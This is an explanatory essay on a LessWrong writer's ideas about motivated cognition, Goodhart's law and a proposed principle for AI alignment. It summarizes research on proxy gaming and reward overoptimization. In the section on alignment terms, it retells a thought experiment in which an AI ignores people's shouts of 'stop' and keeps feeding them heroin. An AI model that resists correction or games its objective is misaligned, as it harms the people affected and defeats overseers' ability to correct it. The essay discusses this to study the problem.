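# Q Home on Goodhart's law and motivated cognition in human minds

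## What are Goodhart's law and motivated cognition, and where does Q Home write about them?

Q Home is the pen name of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Q Home's November 2022 essay, *Motivated Cognition and the Multiverse of Truth*, defends motivated cognition, the psychologists' term for letting wishes guide belief. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, from April 2025, argues that people can value only what they could understand or influence, and that this limit could help stop an AI from cheating on the goals its designers set. This essay draws on Goodhart's law, an observation from economics about what happens to a measure once people start to aim at it.

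### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it to control something. Most people now know the shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that officials graded on how many shoes it made. The number of shoes was a fair proxy for productivity until the factory began making large quantities of tiny, useless ones.

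*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This collapse can have quite different causes, and the paper distinguishes four variants.

- Regressional: anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in.
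- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when someone assumes that the link between altitude and wind speed near the ground continues far above it.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes and breaks the link, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals breaks the link, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India in which British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

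Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as the most basic because it affects every inexact measure. Their model is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal and M is the measure. If G and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate who scores 3 points above average on M will, on average, be only 1.5 points above average on G, with luck accounting for the other 1.5. Choosing by M still beats choosing at random in this case, and it is the best available method if M is all anyone can see.

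The causal variant is easier to overlook. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, gives a hypothetical example of it. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a grading model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high grades then yields longer answers that are no better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether aiming at a measure backfires depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Optimization is more likely to be counterproductive when the tail is long, so that enormous errors are not especially rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi later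 added a benign form in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* and offered a formalization that does not assume statistical independence.

### Goodhart's curse

Suppose someone has to choose among 100 options that are all worth 0, but has only an estimate of each option's value. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are positive as often as negative, and they average zero. If the person picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 2.5 on average, even though the option is worth 0.

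Searching through more options makes the disappointment bigger. The winning score would average about 1.5 with 10 options and about 3.9 with 10,000, while the true value would still be 0. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on LessWrong about the risks of AI, called the combination of this curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". It means that someone who picks the option that scores best on an imperfect estimate of value tends to pick one whose value the estimate exaggerates.

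Unequal errors are worse, because choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select the ones the chooser understands least. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because a $100 error can easily make a losing action look better than all the good ones.

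The standard remedy is to distrust high scores in proportion to how noisy they are, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a prior estimate in light of evidence. Someone who already knew that the 100 options hardly differ would discount the 2.5 almost entirely. *Embedded Agency* therefore treats the regressional variant as the easiest to beat. But the remedy needs a sound prior and a sound estimate of how large the errors are, and a wide enough search will find the flaws in those too. The exact conditions under which the curse applies are also unsettled, and LessWrong has no convincing statement of them, as its own page on the subject says.

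The arithmetic applies to people as well as machines, so a person who looks through a hundred flats, job offers or theories and picks the most impressive one faces the same problem.

### Motivated cognition

Motivated cognition ordinarily means believing something because one wants it to be true. LessWrong's *Motivated Reasoning*, which uses the more common name, applies the term to various mental processes that lead to desired conclusions whether or not those conclusions are true. It lists confirmation bias, rationalization and self-deception as related concepts. People can engage in motivated reasoning even when they consider the evidence. For example, a smoker may read two studies of tobacco with apparent care, but search for flaws in the one that found harm and readily accept the reassuring one.

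Psychologists usually count motivated cognition as a bias because it weakens the link between belief and fact. A belief is evidence about the world only if it would have been different had the world been different. A smoker's wish for cigarettes to be harmless would be just as strong if they were deadly, so a conclusion based on that wish is not evidence about cigarettes. Uneven scrutiny is not always motivated cognition, though. It is reasonable to look harder at a new finding that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence, and this can look much the same to an observer.

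Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that motivated reasoning arises when the brain takes a sensible way of learning what to do and misapplies it to working out what is true. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a better result than expected and weakens whatever led to a worse one. This works well for plans, since someone who travels to a country full of lions and meets one at close quarters should become less inclined to plan such trips. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so a brain that applied the same rule to perception would learn to stop seeing lions.

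Q Home uses the term differently, for reasoning from one's most important wishes together with the facts.

### Terms from AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Part of it is value specification, the problem of stating what people want or teaching it to an AI. Designers commonly train an AI by rewarding it according to some measure, called the outer objective, which is distinct from the intent behind it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* starts from the premise that nobody can practically write a reward that captures a complex real-world task perfectly, so it treats the reward as a proxy. It reports experiments across a wide range of environments, in many of which optimizing an imperfect reward beyond a critical point lowered performance on the true objective.

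A thought experiment in LessWrong's page on Goodhart's curse shows how an error in an AI's specification could stay hidden until the AI learns more. Designers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain formula extracts from human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about the formula's result and heeds them. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the formula favours feeding people heroin. Shouts of "stop!" no longer give it any new evidence about the result, so it carries on.

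An AI in that condition lacks corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and not to resist or manipulate its overseers. The standard example, which appears in Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment*, is a suspend button. A corrigible AI would have no reason to interfere with anyone pressing it.

Some researchers hope to avoid part of the specification problem by building a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would carry out limited instructions without pursuing the whole of human values on its own. It could also keep to methods similar to ones people had already approved, which would leave fewer options that could turn out to be errors. Q Home's 2025 proposal is for a system of this kind.

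### Q Home's posts

In their profile, Q Home, who also goes by LemonUniverse, describes the work as philosophical or conceptual research and claims no mathematical or programming skills, only knowledge of various concepts from mathematics and computer science. Q Home also disowns some posts from before 2024 as "bad", attributing this to great uncertainty at the time about how events would develop. Q Home does not identify those posts, so it is unclear whether Q Home would still defend all of the 2022 essay.

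Judging by votes and comments, Q Home's posts have had few readers. *Motivated Cognition and the Multiverse of Truth*, published on 22 November 2022, has 8 points (LessWrong's tally of readers' votes) and 16 comments. *Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment?*, published on 7 September 2022, has 3 points and 15 comments, and is the only post by Q Home that LessWrong files under Goodhart's law. A short post of 4 February 2025 on teaching an AI goals about its environment has 16 points and 7 comments.

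*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* followed on 30 April 2025 and drew the most attention of the group. By April 2026 it had 43 points and 34 comments, while the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants of Goodhart's law had 237 points. Only seven people wrote the comments, including Q Home, who wrote 15, and David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the 2018 paper. The essay also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for more technical work, and a survey of technical AI safety research published on LessWrong in December 2025 links to it.

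Q Home hardly connects Goodhart's law and motivated cognition in these essays. The 2022 essay is about how people form beliefs and does not mention Goodhart's law by name. Q Home comes closest in remarking that some people who once wanted good things for themselves end up chasing abstractions such as infinite wealth or power. Q Home uses this remark to make the point that wishing well is hard, though it also sounds like a case of a proxy displacing a goal.

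The 2025 essay, by contrast, does not discuss motivated cognition but has a section on Goodhart's curse. Q Home presents the curse mainly as a way for an AI to go wrong, although one example concerns players who finish a video game quickly by exploiting its glitches. On human minds, Q Home claims that people by default care only about variables they could in principle easily understand or influence. A variable is any changing feature of the world, seen or unseen, that someone might care about or act on. Q Home's comprehensibility ordering ranks variables from the easiest to the hardest for people to understand or influence.

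Q Home does not appear to have published a full post on either theme since the April 2025 essay, which was still the newest in the list in February 2026. Two notes on Q Home's page for short pieces, from May and August 2025, link back to it. By September 2026, Q Home was instead writing in the profile about what unifies separate computations into an understanding of something, or into a mind. In a passage close to the earlier themes, Q Home suggests that any mind whose coherence is not accidental must have a centre, some minimal computation that can check whether all the others are working towards the same ends.

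## Can wishes be a guide to what is true?

In the November 2022 essay, Q Home defends one version of motivated cognition. Q Home thinks it has "a serious chance" of being a good way to decide what to believe, and that if it is, it matters as much as the scientific method or Bayes' theorem. Q Home later disowned some unnamed posts from this period.

### Local and global wishes

Q Home distinguishes local wishful thinking from "global" motivated cognition. Local wishful thinking follows some random wish and ignores the facts, as when a person who wants to fly jumps off a cliff. Global motivated cognition combines a person's most important wish with the facts. Q Home compares this with logic, which has to combine all the facts with all the inferences, just as motivated cognition has to combine all the facts with all the wishes. On this account, the jumper forgot about gravity and about wanting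 to stay alive.

Q Home's main example is the belief that most people are, in some important way, equally intelligent. Q Home wishes this to be true because a world where certain people could never reach some levels of intelligence would be "very weird and sad". Q Home admits that the belief is partly a definition, because Q Home is interested in the core of intelligence that everyone shares. But Q Home also means it as a real belief that leads to different expectations and could be proved wrong, for instance if some people had many general skills that others lacked.

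Whether people are equally intelligent depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means whatever everyone shares, people are equal in it however they perform on tests. If it means the skills people use to solve problems, equality is an open question, and large differences in those skills count against it. A wish can reasonably determine which meaning to discuss, but not whether people are equal in problem-solving skills. Q Home is unsure whether the belief in equal intelligence is motivated cognition at all, and suggests that it may only reflect different prior probabilities from those of people who disagree.

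Q Home does not defend belief in God in the same way, arguing that the evidence against God is too strong and that wishes about people should come before wishes about God. So evidence can outweigh a wish, though Q Home gives no rule for how much evidence is needed.

Many people reason from moral wishes without proposing it as a general method. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found that people often know they are reasoning this way and think it acceptable.

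### Uses that do not require wishes to track the truth

Q Home says large parts of the essay are worthwhile even if motivated cognition is wrong. One use is as a memory aid, which can work well without being true. To recall what a philosopher thought, Q Home imagines the most hopeful or interesting position that would fit the philosopher's other beliefs.

Q Home also recommends motivated cognition for conversation and research. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with speakers trusting one another to be relevant and to hold nothing important back. Q Home would add that people should discuss the best version of an idea, or at least mention it if they think it impossible. Q Home also thinks researchers should imagine the perfect solution to a problem, even when it cannot exist.

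Wishes can also help people choose definitions. Before applying Bayes' theorem to a question about intelligence, people have to decide what the word covers, and Q Home points out that no formal rule decides this. Q Home proposes choosing among versions of a concept according to one's interests. This is sensible, since definitions are choices, but it becomes risky when someone picks a definition to suit a wish and then draws conclusions about the word's ordinary meaning.

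Q Home thinks wishes also fill gaps in informal arguments. The essay quotes a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a theologian compares faith in God to trust in a lover. An atheist replies that it is wretched to invent an imaginary friend instead of having a real human lover. The reply is logically weak because it assumes that God is imaginary. Q Home reads it as an appeal to a wish: people should want to love those near them. That wish explains why the reply is persuasive, but has no bearing on whether God exists.

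Another of Q Home's examples comes from the writer Julia Galef. A man says he can't respect a wowho goes home with him on a first date, because doing so is risky. Galef would ask whether he would also lose respect for a friend who walked alone at night through a dangerous part of town. Q Home thinks the man's opinion would be nonsensical even if he answered yes, and objects that nobody should lose respect for another person unless they have to. Q Home's argument is stronger here because the dispute is about how to treat people, and what someone wants is relevant to that in a way it isn't to whether tobacco causes cancer.

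### When is a wish evidence?

The strong claim is that motivated cognition can produce true beliefs about the world. Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and Grognor give the usual opposing view in *Motivated Skepticism*, that emotional disposition towards a claim "isn't generally evidence about its truth". "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Bayes' theorem shows what an exception would require. The calculation that follows is not Q Home's, and its figures are only illustrative.

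Suppose one music student in five has the talent to become a soloist. Among the talented students 60% badly want to be soloists, and among the others 30% do. A student who knows only that she has this wish can work out her chances:

P(talent | wish) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

Her wish raises the probability that she is talented from 0.2 to about 0.33, because talented students are twice as likely to have it. She would still be wrong to conclude that she is talented, since the odds remain two to one against. If 60% of both groups had the wish, it would not be evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.2. Some wishes are evidence against the belief. For example, people long for water mostly when there is none nearby. If the probability of having the wish is 0.3 when the belief is true and 0.6 when it is false, the probability of the belief falls from 0.2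 to 1/9.

So the strong claim needs a reason to think that people wish for things more often when those things are true. Q Home answers the complaint that reality doesn't care about wishes by saying that reality doesn't care about any method of thinking, and that investigating reality can give people their wishes. Q Home also suggests three ways motivated cognition might work "without magic".

Wishes might be a guide to truth in our world by accident. The only way to find out would be to write down many wishes in advance and check how often they matched the facts, compared with guesses made without them. Q Home provides no such record. In a comment, Q Home even says the facts show that motivated cognition doesn't help people avoid death and suffering by default, though it might if more people used it.

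Alternatively, it might be equivalent to logical reasoning, a complicated consequence of logical rules and basic facts. This is most plausible for experts. Q Home cites the pursuit of beauty in physics as motivated cognition. A physicist who finds a theory beautiful may be responding to features that successful theories have shared, without being able to list them. That feeling could be real evidence, but it would come only from the physicist's experience, so anyone who had already taken that experience into account should not count the feeling as well.

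The remaining suggestion is that people can learn about the world by knowing some psychology and filtering other people's opinions. This is the clearest link between wishes and truth, because opinions carry information and motives affect how much. *SotW*, a LessWrong post about avoiding motivated cognition, says that filtered evidence "takes on a different Bayesian import". Suppose a buyer thinks a used car has a 50% chance of being sound, and knows that the seller praises every sound car and 90% of faulty ones. The seller's praise should raise the buyer's estimate only to about 53%. The buyer has reason to discount the praise because the seller wants to sell, but the buyer's own wish for a good car plays no part in the calculation.

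Wishes can also come true because people act on them. Q Home hints at this with chess, where a player often has to play as if the opponent will make a mistake. In the comments on a later LessWrong post, *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, someone who works professionally on control systems similarly argues that people can't try to win without expecting to win, just as an ideal temperature controller predicts that the temperature will match its setting and acts to make the prediction true. Another commenter objected that a controller that relies on predictions must compare the results of different actions, so it can't predict success for all of them. The first commenter replied that most controllers make no such comparisons. Whoever is right, wishes can come true this way only where people's actions affect the outcome, so the mechanism may help a chess player but can't change how intelligent people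 already are.

Q Home comes closest to a Bayesian argument when describing a private experience. Q Home perceives a person's qualities as parts of a single experience, and a quality such as kindness as differing from person to person, like colours in a spectrum. Q Home would not expect to have this experience if motivated cognition were false. This is a claim about likelihoods, but it is hard to see why it should hold, because someone could perceive people this way whether or not wishes were a guide to facts.

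Q Home also writes that if motivated cognition is wrong, "we're probably dead". This is a reason to hope that motivated cognition is right, so it can persuade only someone who already accepts the method. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* warns, partly in jest, that the claim that motivated reasoning is secretly rational is the ultimate thing to reason about in a motivated way. It advises discounting such arguments without dismissing them completely.

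### Penrose, Kant and Leibniz

Q Home also argues that famous theories look like what an intelligent optimist would produce. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that human thought depends on a physical process involving quantum mechanics and gravity that no computer could reproduce. Q Home remembers this theory by imagining the best possibility for humans that is consistent with today's physics, along with the best mathematical facts, and writes that you then "automatically get Penrose's theory."

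Penrose's published reasoning was quite different. As Chalmers explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human thought is uncomputable. Roughly, any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Penrose thinks people can see that these are true anyway. Stuart Hameroff later contributed the idea that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside brain cells. A wish for humans to be special could explain why the theory appeals to someone, but it would fit belief in an immortal soul just as well and doesn't point to Gödel, gravity or microtubules.

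One commenter rejected the example outright, arguing that the best facts for humans would be something like "alignment is easy", with a friendly AI built next week. The commenter added that one could get Penrose's theory from a wish only by assuming that Penrose had very peculiar wishes. Q Home replied that the example concerned the most interesting possibility within physics and mathematics, and that Penrose's theory was "a local maximum of optimism, not the global maximum". Q Home conceded part of the point but said the method still helps one remember Penrose's opinions.

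Another commenter defended Q Home, saying they would like Penrose's theory to be true because it would make consciousness special, unify the mind, set humans apart from machines and rescue free will. Someone replied that if brains did perform such uncomputable feats, scientists would describe the process with equations and recreate it in a laboratory, and it would join "the dull catalogue of common things". The commenters disagreed about whether the theory would be good news, so it is hard to see how its goodness could have predicted whether it was true.

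The wishes in Q Home's account of Kant are even looser. Q Home calls it "convenient" for moral law to be unconditional, "the most interesting possibility" for morality to combine choice with obligation, and "very simple and beautiful" for moral law to come from not treating people as tools. Nearly any doctrine would be appealing in at least one such way. An unconditional moral law can also be very inconvenient. In a post published six days earlier, Q Home discusses Kant's view that one may not lie even to a would-be murderer looking for one's friend.

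Q Home's summary of Leibniz has the same problem. Q Home says that monism, the idea that everything is a single thing, is convenient, and that Leibniz replaced causality with harmony because causality is complicated and boring. But Leibniz believed in infinitely many simple substances, and plenty of philosophers have found causality interesting. A fair test would give the facts available to Kant or Leibniz to people who don't know their theories, then ask them to pick the real theories out from invented rivals. Q Home does not report such a test, and the summaries show only that someone who already knows a theory can describe it as attractive.

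Q Home similarly claims that misconceptions in science are easy to filter out because they are boring. But some are more exciting than the truth. Many people believe that entangled particles could carry messages faster than light, which would be wonderful, but quantum mechanics rules it out. Q Home answers that a truly interesting misconception is "worth making". That may be true, but it means no longer relying on boredom to filter out misconceptions.

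People's wishes can also conflict. Q Home accepts the consensus among alignment researchers that simply encoding good values in an AI won't work, and explains that Q Home would not want this solution to work. The commenter who brought up friendly AI treated easy alignment as the best news imaginable. A method that starts from wishes would need a way to decide between these two people, and Q Home does not give one.

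### A strong claim, a weak claim and a missing definition

The same commenter accused Q Home of sliding from the claim that motivated cognition produces true beliefs to the much weaker claim that some people use it, so one has to understand it to predict them. The commenter called this a motte and bailey, which means defending an easily defended claim under attack and then returning to a more ambitious one. Q Home replied that most parts of the essay are openly labelled as applying even if motivated cognition is wrong, that the stronger claims return later, and that the weaker claim is interesting enough on its own. The point about labelling is fair, but the weaker claims take up much of the essay and don't support the stronger one.

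Several readers had trouble understanding the essay. One found its ideas reasonable and important but called the presentation "quite sloppy" and still did not know what Q Home meant by "motivated cognition". This reader suggested starting with smaller, more specific claims. Another compared the essay to attempts to describe Zen, and someone asked to see the "gears" of the idea. Q Home offered to analyse more examples, such as the arguments of LessWrong's critics, and suggested that readers ask themselves whether they would have analysed the subject in such depth.

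The reader who had mentioned Zen then asked Q Home to "taboo" the term. *Taboo Your Words* describes this as a technique for people confused about a philosophical question. They try to think without the troublesome word or any short synonym, and describe what they can observe and how the thing works inside. Two people arguing over free will, for instance, would each say, without using the phrase, what they think people do or don't have.

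Q Home answered that motivated cognition can fill gaps in informal arguments, help choose definitions, tie abstract labels to real things, add something to "truth" and "simplicity" when one can't estimate them directly, and "turn Bayesianism inside-out". The essay explains this last idea as starting from one vague event, such as everything turning out all right, and modelling all other events by applying it repeatedly, with each repetition adding complexity and lowering the probability. Q Home admits to not knowing enough mathematics to check this, and there is no rule for how far the probability should fall.

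The list clarifies what Q Home wants motivated cognition to do, but it contains no procedure. Q Home's formula, "motivations + facts = truth", also lacks one, because it doesn't specify how much weight to give a wish when the facts contradict it.

One commenter wondered whether Q Home was describing "plain old instrumental rationality", the skill of choosing whatever serves one's goals. Q Home asked how instrumental rationality models informal argument, and added that in a very general sense anything Q Home believes to work is instrumental rationality. That sense excludes almost nothing. In the ordinary sense, the commenter's description fits much of the essay, since choosing a useful definition and imagining an ideal solution both serve a goal, but it does not fit the strong claim, which is about what is true.

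### The multiverse of truth

The essay ends with a theory that Q Home considers more general than motivated cognition. People who assess ideas informally always consider something besides truth, such as beauty, convenience or how informative a statement is, and Q Home proposes that each of these is itself a kind of truth. Every statement then has its own standard of truth and its own universe, and a person decides whether it is true by choosing a universe. Any two statements are equivalent in some universe, which Q Home thinks explains why wishes can so often resemble logic. *Method of statements*, which Q Home published on 16 November 2022, applies the theory by recommending that people split an idea into small statements and look for what is true or interesting in each before judging the whole. That advice is useful without the multiverse, and a smoker still needs to know whether cigarettes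 are harmless in this universe, even if they are harmless in another.

### When the wishing goes wrong

According to Q Home, people "turn into paperclip maximizers" when their "wishing mechanism" breaks. They wanted good things as children but grow up to chase infinite wealth or power, and others die as a result.

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, a very capable AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI doesn't hate people, but their bodies and cities contain material for paperclips, and it never has enough.

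A person could come to pursue money much as a paperclip maximizer pursues paperclips. Up to a point, money is a good proxy for food, safety and time with friends, but someone who pursues it without limit may give up all of these to get more, which would be an extremal Goodhart effect. The comparison is inexact because the paperclip maximizer never had a goal other than paperclips, so its proxy did not replace an earlier one. Q Home's villains did once want something better, and Q Home does not explain how they stopped wanting it.

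A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that motivated reasoning may arise whenever one part of the mind generates thoughts and learns to exploit the weaknesses of another part that evaluates them. This would connect it more directly with Goodhart's law. The post gives the example of someone playing a computer game at 10 pm who decides that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. The commenter wonders whether frightened children who cover their eyes are doing something similar, since this removes the warning without removing the danger.

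If wishes can break in these ways, people need to check them before using them to check beliefs. Q Home's requirement to consider all of one's wishes may help someone who still has some of their old wishes. But someone who now wants only infinite wealth would sincerely call it their most important wish, and could combine it with every available fact without noticing that anything had gone wrong.

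## Do the limits of human understanding limit what people can value?

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* proposes that by default people care only about variables they could easily comprehend or optimize (push in a chosen direction). On this view, the things people care about have to behave fairly simply, even if the laws of physics are endlessly complicated.

People can meet this condition without knowing that a variable exists. Q Home notes that cave people could easily have optimized the number of stone knives made of quantum waves, since every stone knife they made would have added one. As Q Home words the principle, people also don't need to be able to influence a variable if they can comprehend it. Nobody can change how their great-grandparents lived, but people know what hunger is and can care whether their great-grandparents went hungry.

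### How new values grow from old ones

Q Home first argues that if something was too hard for people in the past to comprehend or influence, they could not have pursued it, so it was not one of their values. Early humans, for instance, knew nothing about genes, so they could not have wanted to spread them, though they did want food and children.

Q Home also claims that new values always grow from old ones. People come to enjoy subtle pleasures because these resemble simpler pleasures, and they find elaborate ideas of fairness appealing because these resemble plainer ones. Q Home thinks introspection is enough to show this, and adds that prehistoric people already valued friendship, love and adventure, and that huge advances in knowledge have not changed human values much. So people today are unlikely to value something that is hard to comprehend or influence, even if they now have the means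 to understand it, unless it is connected to something simpler.

That exception is broad. A physicist may devote a career to quantum entanglement, a link between particles that has no counterpart among everyday objects. The interest probably grew out of a child's curiosity about how things work, so Q Home can call it connected to something simple. But a value can change a great deal through many small steps, and Q Home does not limit their number. We can therefore infer little from a value's simple origins about how complicated it can become.

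Q Home accepts that the principle is false for some possible value systems and is empirical in that sense. But Q Home considers it true a priori for humans, no matter how wrong their beliefs about the world are. Q Home describes everything people can comprehend or influence as a bubble of simplicity in a sea of complexity, and argues that the bubble must exist because otherwise all human values would be incoherent and the world would be incomprehensible or uncontrollable. Q Home compares this to Kant's proposal that objects must conform to the mind.

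Even if this argument works, it shows only that the bubble exists. People could still value many things inside it and some things outside it without all their values becoming incoherent. Q Home's other support comes largely from introspection, such as the remark that human ability to comprehend things doesn't seem to have very many dimensions. That observation about people could be mistaken.

### How to rank variables

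To build the comprehensibility ordering, Q Home starts with variables that describe what people sense and chooses a set of properties, called X, that make such variables easy to comprehend. The example is a green ball in someone's field of vision. The ball is easier to follow if it

- moves continuously, without jumping from place to place
- moves smoothly, without abrupt changes of direction
- moves slowly compared with other things in view
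- has few distinct parts.

Any other variable, visible or hidden, can then be classed by how many X properties it has. The most comprehensible class is V1, the next is V2, and so on to Vn. If X contained only the four properties above, a slowly rolling ball would have all of them. A fly moves continuously and has few parts, but it is fast and turns abruptly, so it would have two. Static on an old television would have none.

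Q Home believes the classes can run from V1 to Vn without gaps or sudden jumps in complexity. Variables in the later classes are less constrained, so they may predict more. For example, describing a diamond as atoms can explain why it burns at high temperatures, while describing its shape and sparkle cannot.

Q Home ranks how easy variables are to influence by the actions that can influence them. Some variables describe what a person does, and Q Home sorts these by the same properties into A1, A2 and so on to An, starting with the simplest. If changes in an action go with changes in another variable, Q Home counts the action as able to optimize that variable. A variable that responds to an action in A1 is therefore easier to influence than one that responds only to an action in A9.

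Q Home calls this definition incomplete. One gap is that it doesn't distinguish correlation from influence. Opening an umbrella is a simple action that people take when it rains, but it doesn't cause the rain. The definition would need to account for what happens when someone performs the action at arbitrarily chosen times.

Q Home also accepts that combining many properties into one scale requires arbitrary choices. A chair is easier to comprehend than a fly because it is bigger and slower, but trains and dogs are harder to compare, since a train is large and fast, while a dog has a brain and doesn't run on rails. Q Home also ranks anger as easier to comprehend than love, because simple actions can trigger it. Most people value love far more than anger, so a variable's place in the ordering can show at most whether people are able to care about it, not how much they do.

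### Diamonds and extra lives

Q Home applies the ordering to five things that have to do with diamonds, and predicts how likely people are to care about each.

- Images of diamonds, and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds, are the easiest to comprehend and influence, so people are most likely to care about these two.
- Individual atoms inside a diamond are less likely to matter to people, because they are so small that people can hardly interact with them.
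- Individual photons bouncing off a diamond come lower still. They move far too fast for people to deal with, though they are otherwise fairly comprehensible.
- Quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and those of other objects come last, because their logic is so unlike that of the everyday world.

Q Home's measure ranks a cloud of atoms high, but not single atoms, because it concerns how a thing behaves in normal circumstances, and the cloud behaves like a small hard stone. In the same sense, Q Home says, a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up his spear, even though he knows no atomic theory.

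The ranking puts images of diamonds level with real diamonds at the top, though a buyer who pays for a diamond does not want a picture of one. Q Home had approached this problem in the short post of 4 February 2025, asking how an AI that watches a room through a camera could learn to care about the animals in it and not their images. Q Home answered that people care by default about objects they can deal with in daily life, and that such objects have to behave much as they appear to. An AI could therefore look for a model of the world that contains many objects with the same kinds of movement and size as the animals on the screen. The April essay extends this idea from everyday objects to a ranking of all variables.

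Q Home also compares the search for what people value to a way of cheating at video games. A player who wants infinite lives uses a program that lists every variable in the game's memory. The player loses a life and discards every variable that has not decreased, then gains a life and discards every variable that has not increased. While the number of lives stays the same, the player discards any variable that changes. If the memory held a million variables and one in ten of the irrelevant ones passed each test by chance, only about one irrelevant variable would be left after six tests.

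Q Home thinks the variables people care about can be found in a similar way, by discarding those that don't change according to certain simple rules. But the player knows how lives behave and tests for that behavior, whereas the X properties are very general. A pebble on a distant beach would have all of them, and hardly anyone cares about it. So the filter could list things people might value, but something else would have to pick out the ones they actually value.

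Q Home mentions that the search often ends with two variables, the actual number of lives and the number on the screen. The displayed number is a proxy for the actual one, and the filter can't separate them because they have always changed together. The player can tell which is which by changing one and playing on. Similarly, someone who wonders whether they value their work or only the praise for it may need to work without praise for a while to find out.

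### Would a mind with simple values cheat itself?

Q Home uses the principle to interpret shard theory, an account of how values form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the version by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in which a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and the person gradually acquires a "shard" that favours friendship. According to LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, large networks can contain quite intelligent shards, and negotiation between shards might explain why people act against their better judgement.

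Shard theorists distinguish between valuing a thing and valuing a high score from the part of the mind that judges it. Someone who wants the highest possible score has a reason to fool that part of the mind. In Q Home's restatement, agents that learn by reward come to value simple variables for their own sake early on, which makes them unlikely to game their own values later by manipulating complicated variables. Q Home expects this to hold for any agent whose intelligence and values develop gradually and who never completely abandons its earlier values.

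On this account, someone who values the company of friends has no reason to take a drug that only produces the feeling of company. But that feeling is also a simple thing to value, and someone who learned to value it would have a reason to take the drug. Taking it would also be easy, because a simple action can change a very complicated variable. People drank alcohol for thousands of years before anyone knew how it acts on the brain.

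A simple variable can also be a poor proxy. Money is easy to count, and the people in Q Home's 2022 essay who chase infinite wealth never have to deal with anything they can't understand. TsviBT's *Human wanting* (2023), which catalogues the kinds of things people want, gives eating sweets as an example of goodharting. Early simple values may keep people from gaming themselves in exotic ways, but they don't prevent the ordinary ways.

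In a later profile note that bears on the same problem, Q Home says that a coherent mind needs a centre to check its other computations, because something much less intelligent than a person can still plot against that person, and the same is true of the computations inside a brain. Q Home cites a related essay by TsviBT (2023), another LessWrong writer, who asks whether some small part of a mind could act as a "locus of control". TsviBT leaves open that some minds have no such part, and suggests that a tendency, a balance of forces or something like parliamentary debate might direct a mind instead.

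That possibility weakens Q Home's argument, because the parts of a mind could check one another without any one part checking all the others. Other parts of the mind might also learn to exploit a centre's weaknesses, as the commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* thought they exploit whatever evaluates their thoughts.

### Friendship, food and future minds

In the comments on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, TsviBT called the principle incorrect, arguing that human values rest on pointers that people are not supposed to be able to follow all the way. In programming, a pointer is a stored address where a program can find something else. Friendship points at another mind, which nobody fully understands and which appeals partly because it can surprise. Fun points at novelty, and so at things a person does not yet understand. TsviBT calls such values provisional, a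 term that *Provisionality* (TsviBT, 2023) applies to parts of a mind that it makes sense to treat as open to revision, often because the mind does not yet fully understand them.

Q Home replied that people who seem to value something incomprehensible really value its comprehensible properties. Q Home compared this to a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random. A person may not understand the generator well enough to want it to be in a particular state, but can still want it to keep its present rules, whatever they are. Q Home thinks caring about a friend is similar.

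This answers the point about fun fairly well, since a person can want to be surprised without knowing what the surprise will be. Friendship is a harder case. People usually want their friends to develop and not just keep their present rules, but they would be horrified if a cult brainwashed a friend. Telling growth from brainwashing may take a better understanding of the friend's mind than anyone has, and "whatever it is" does not supply that understanding.

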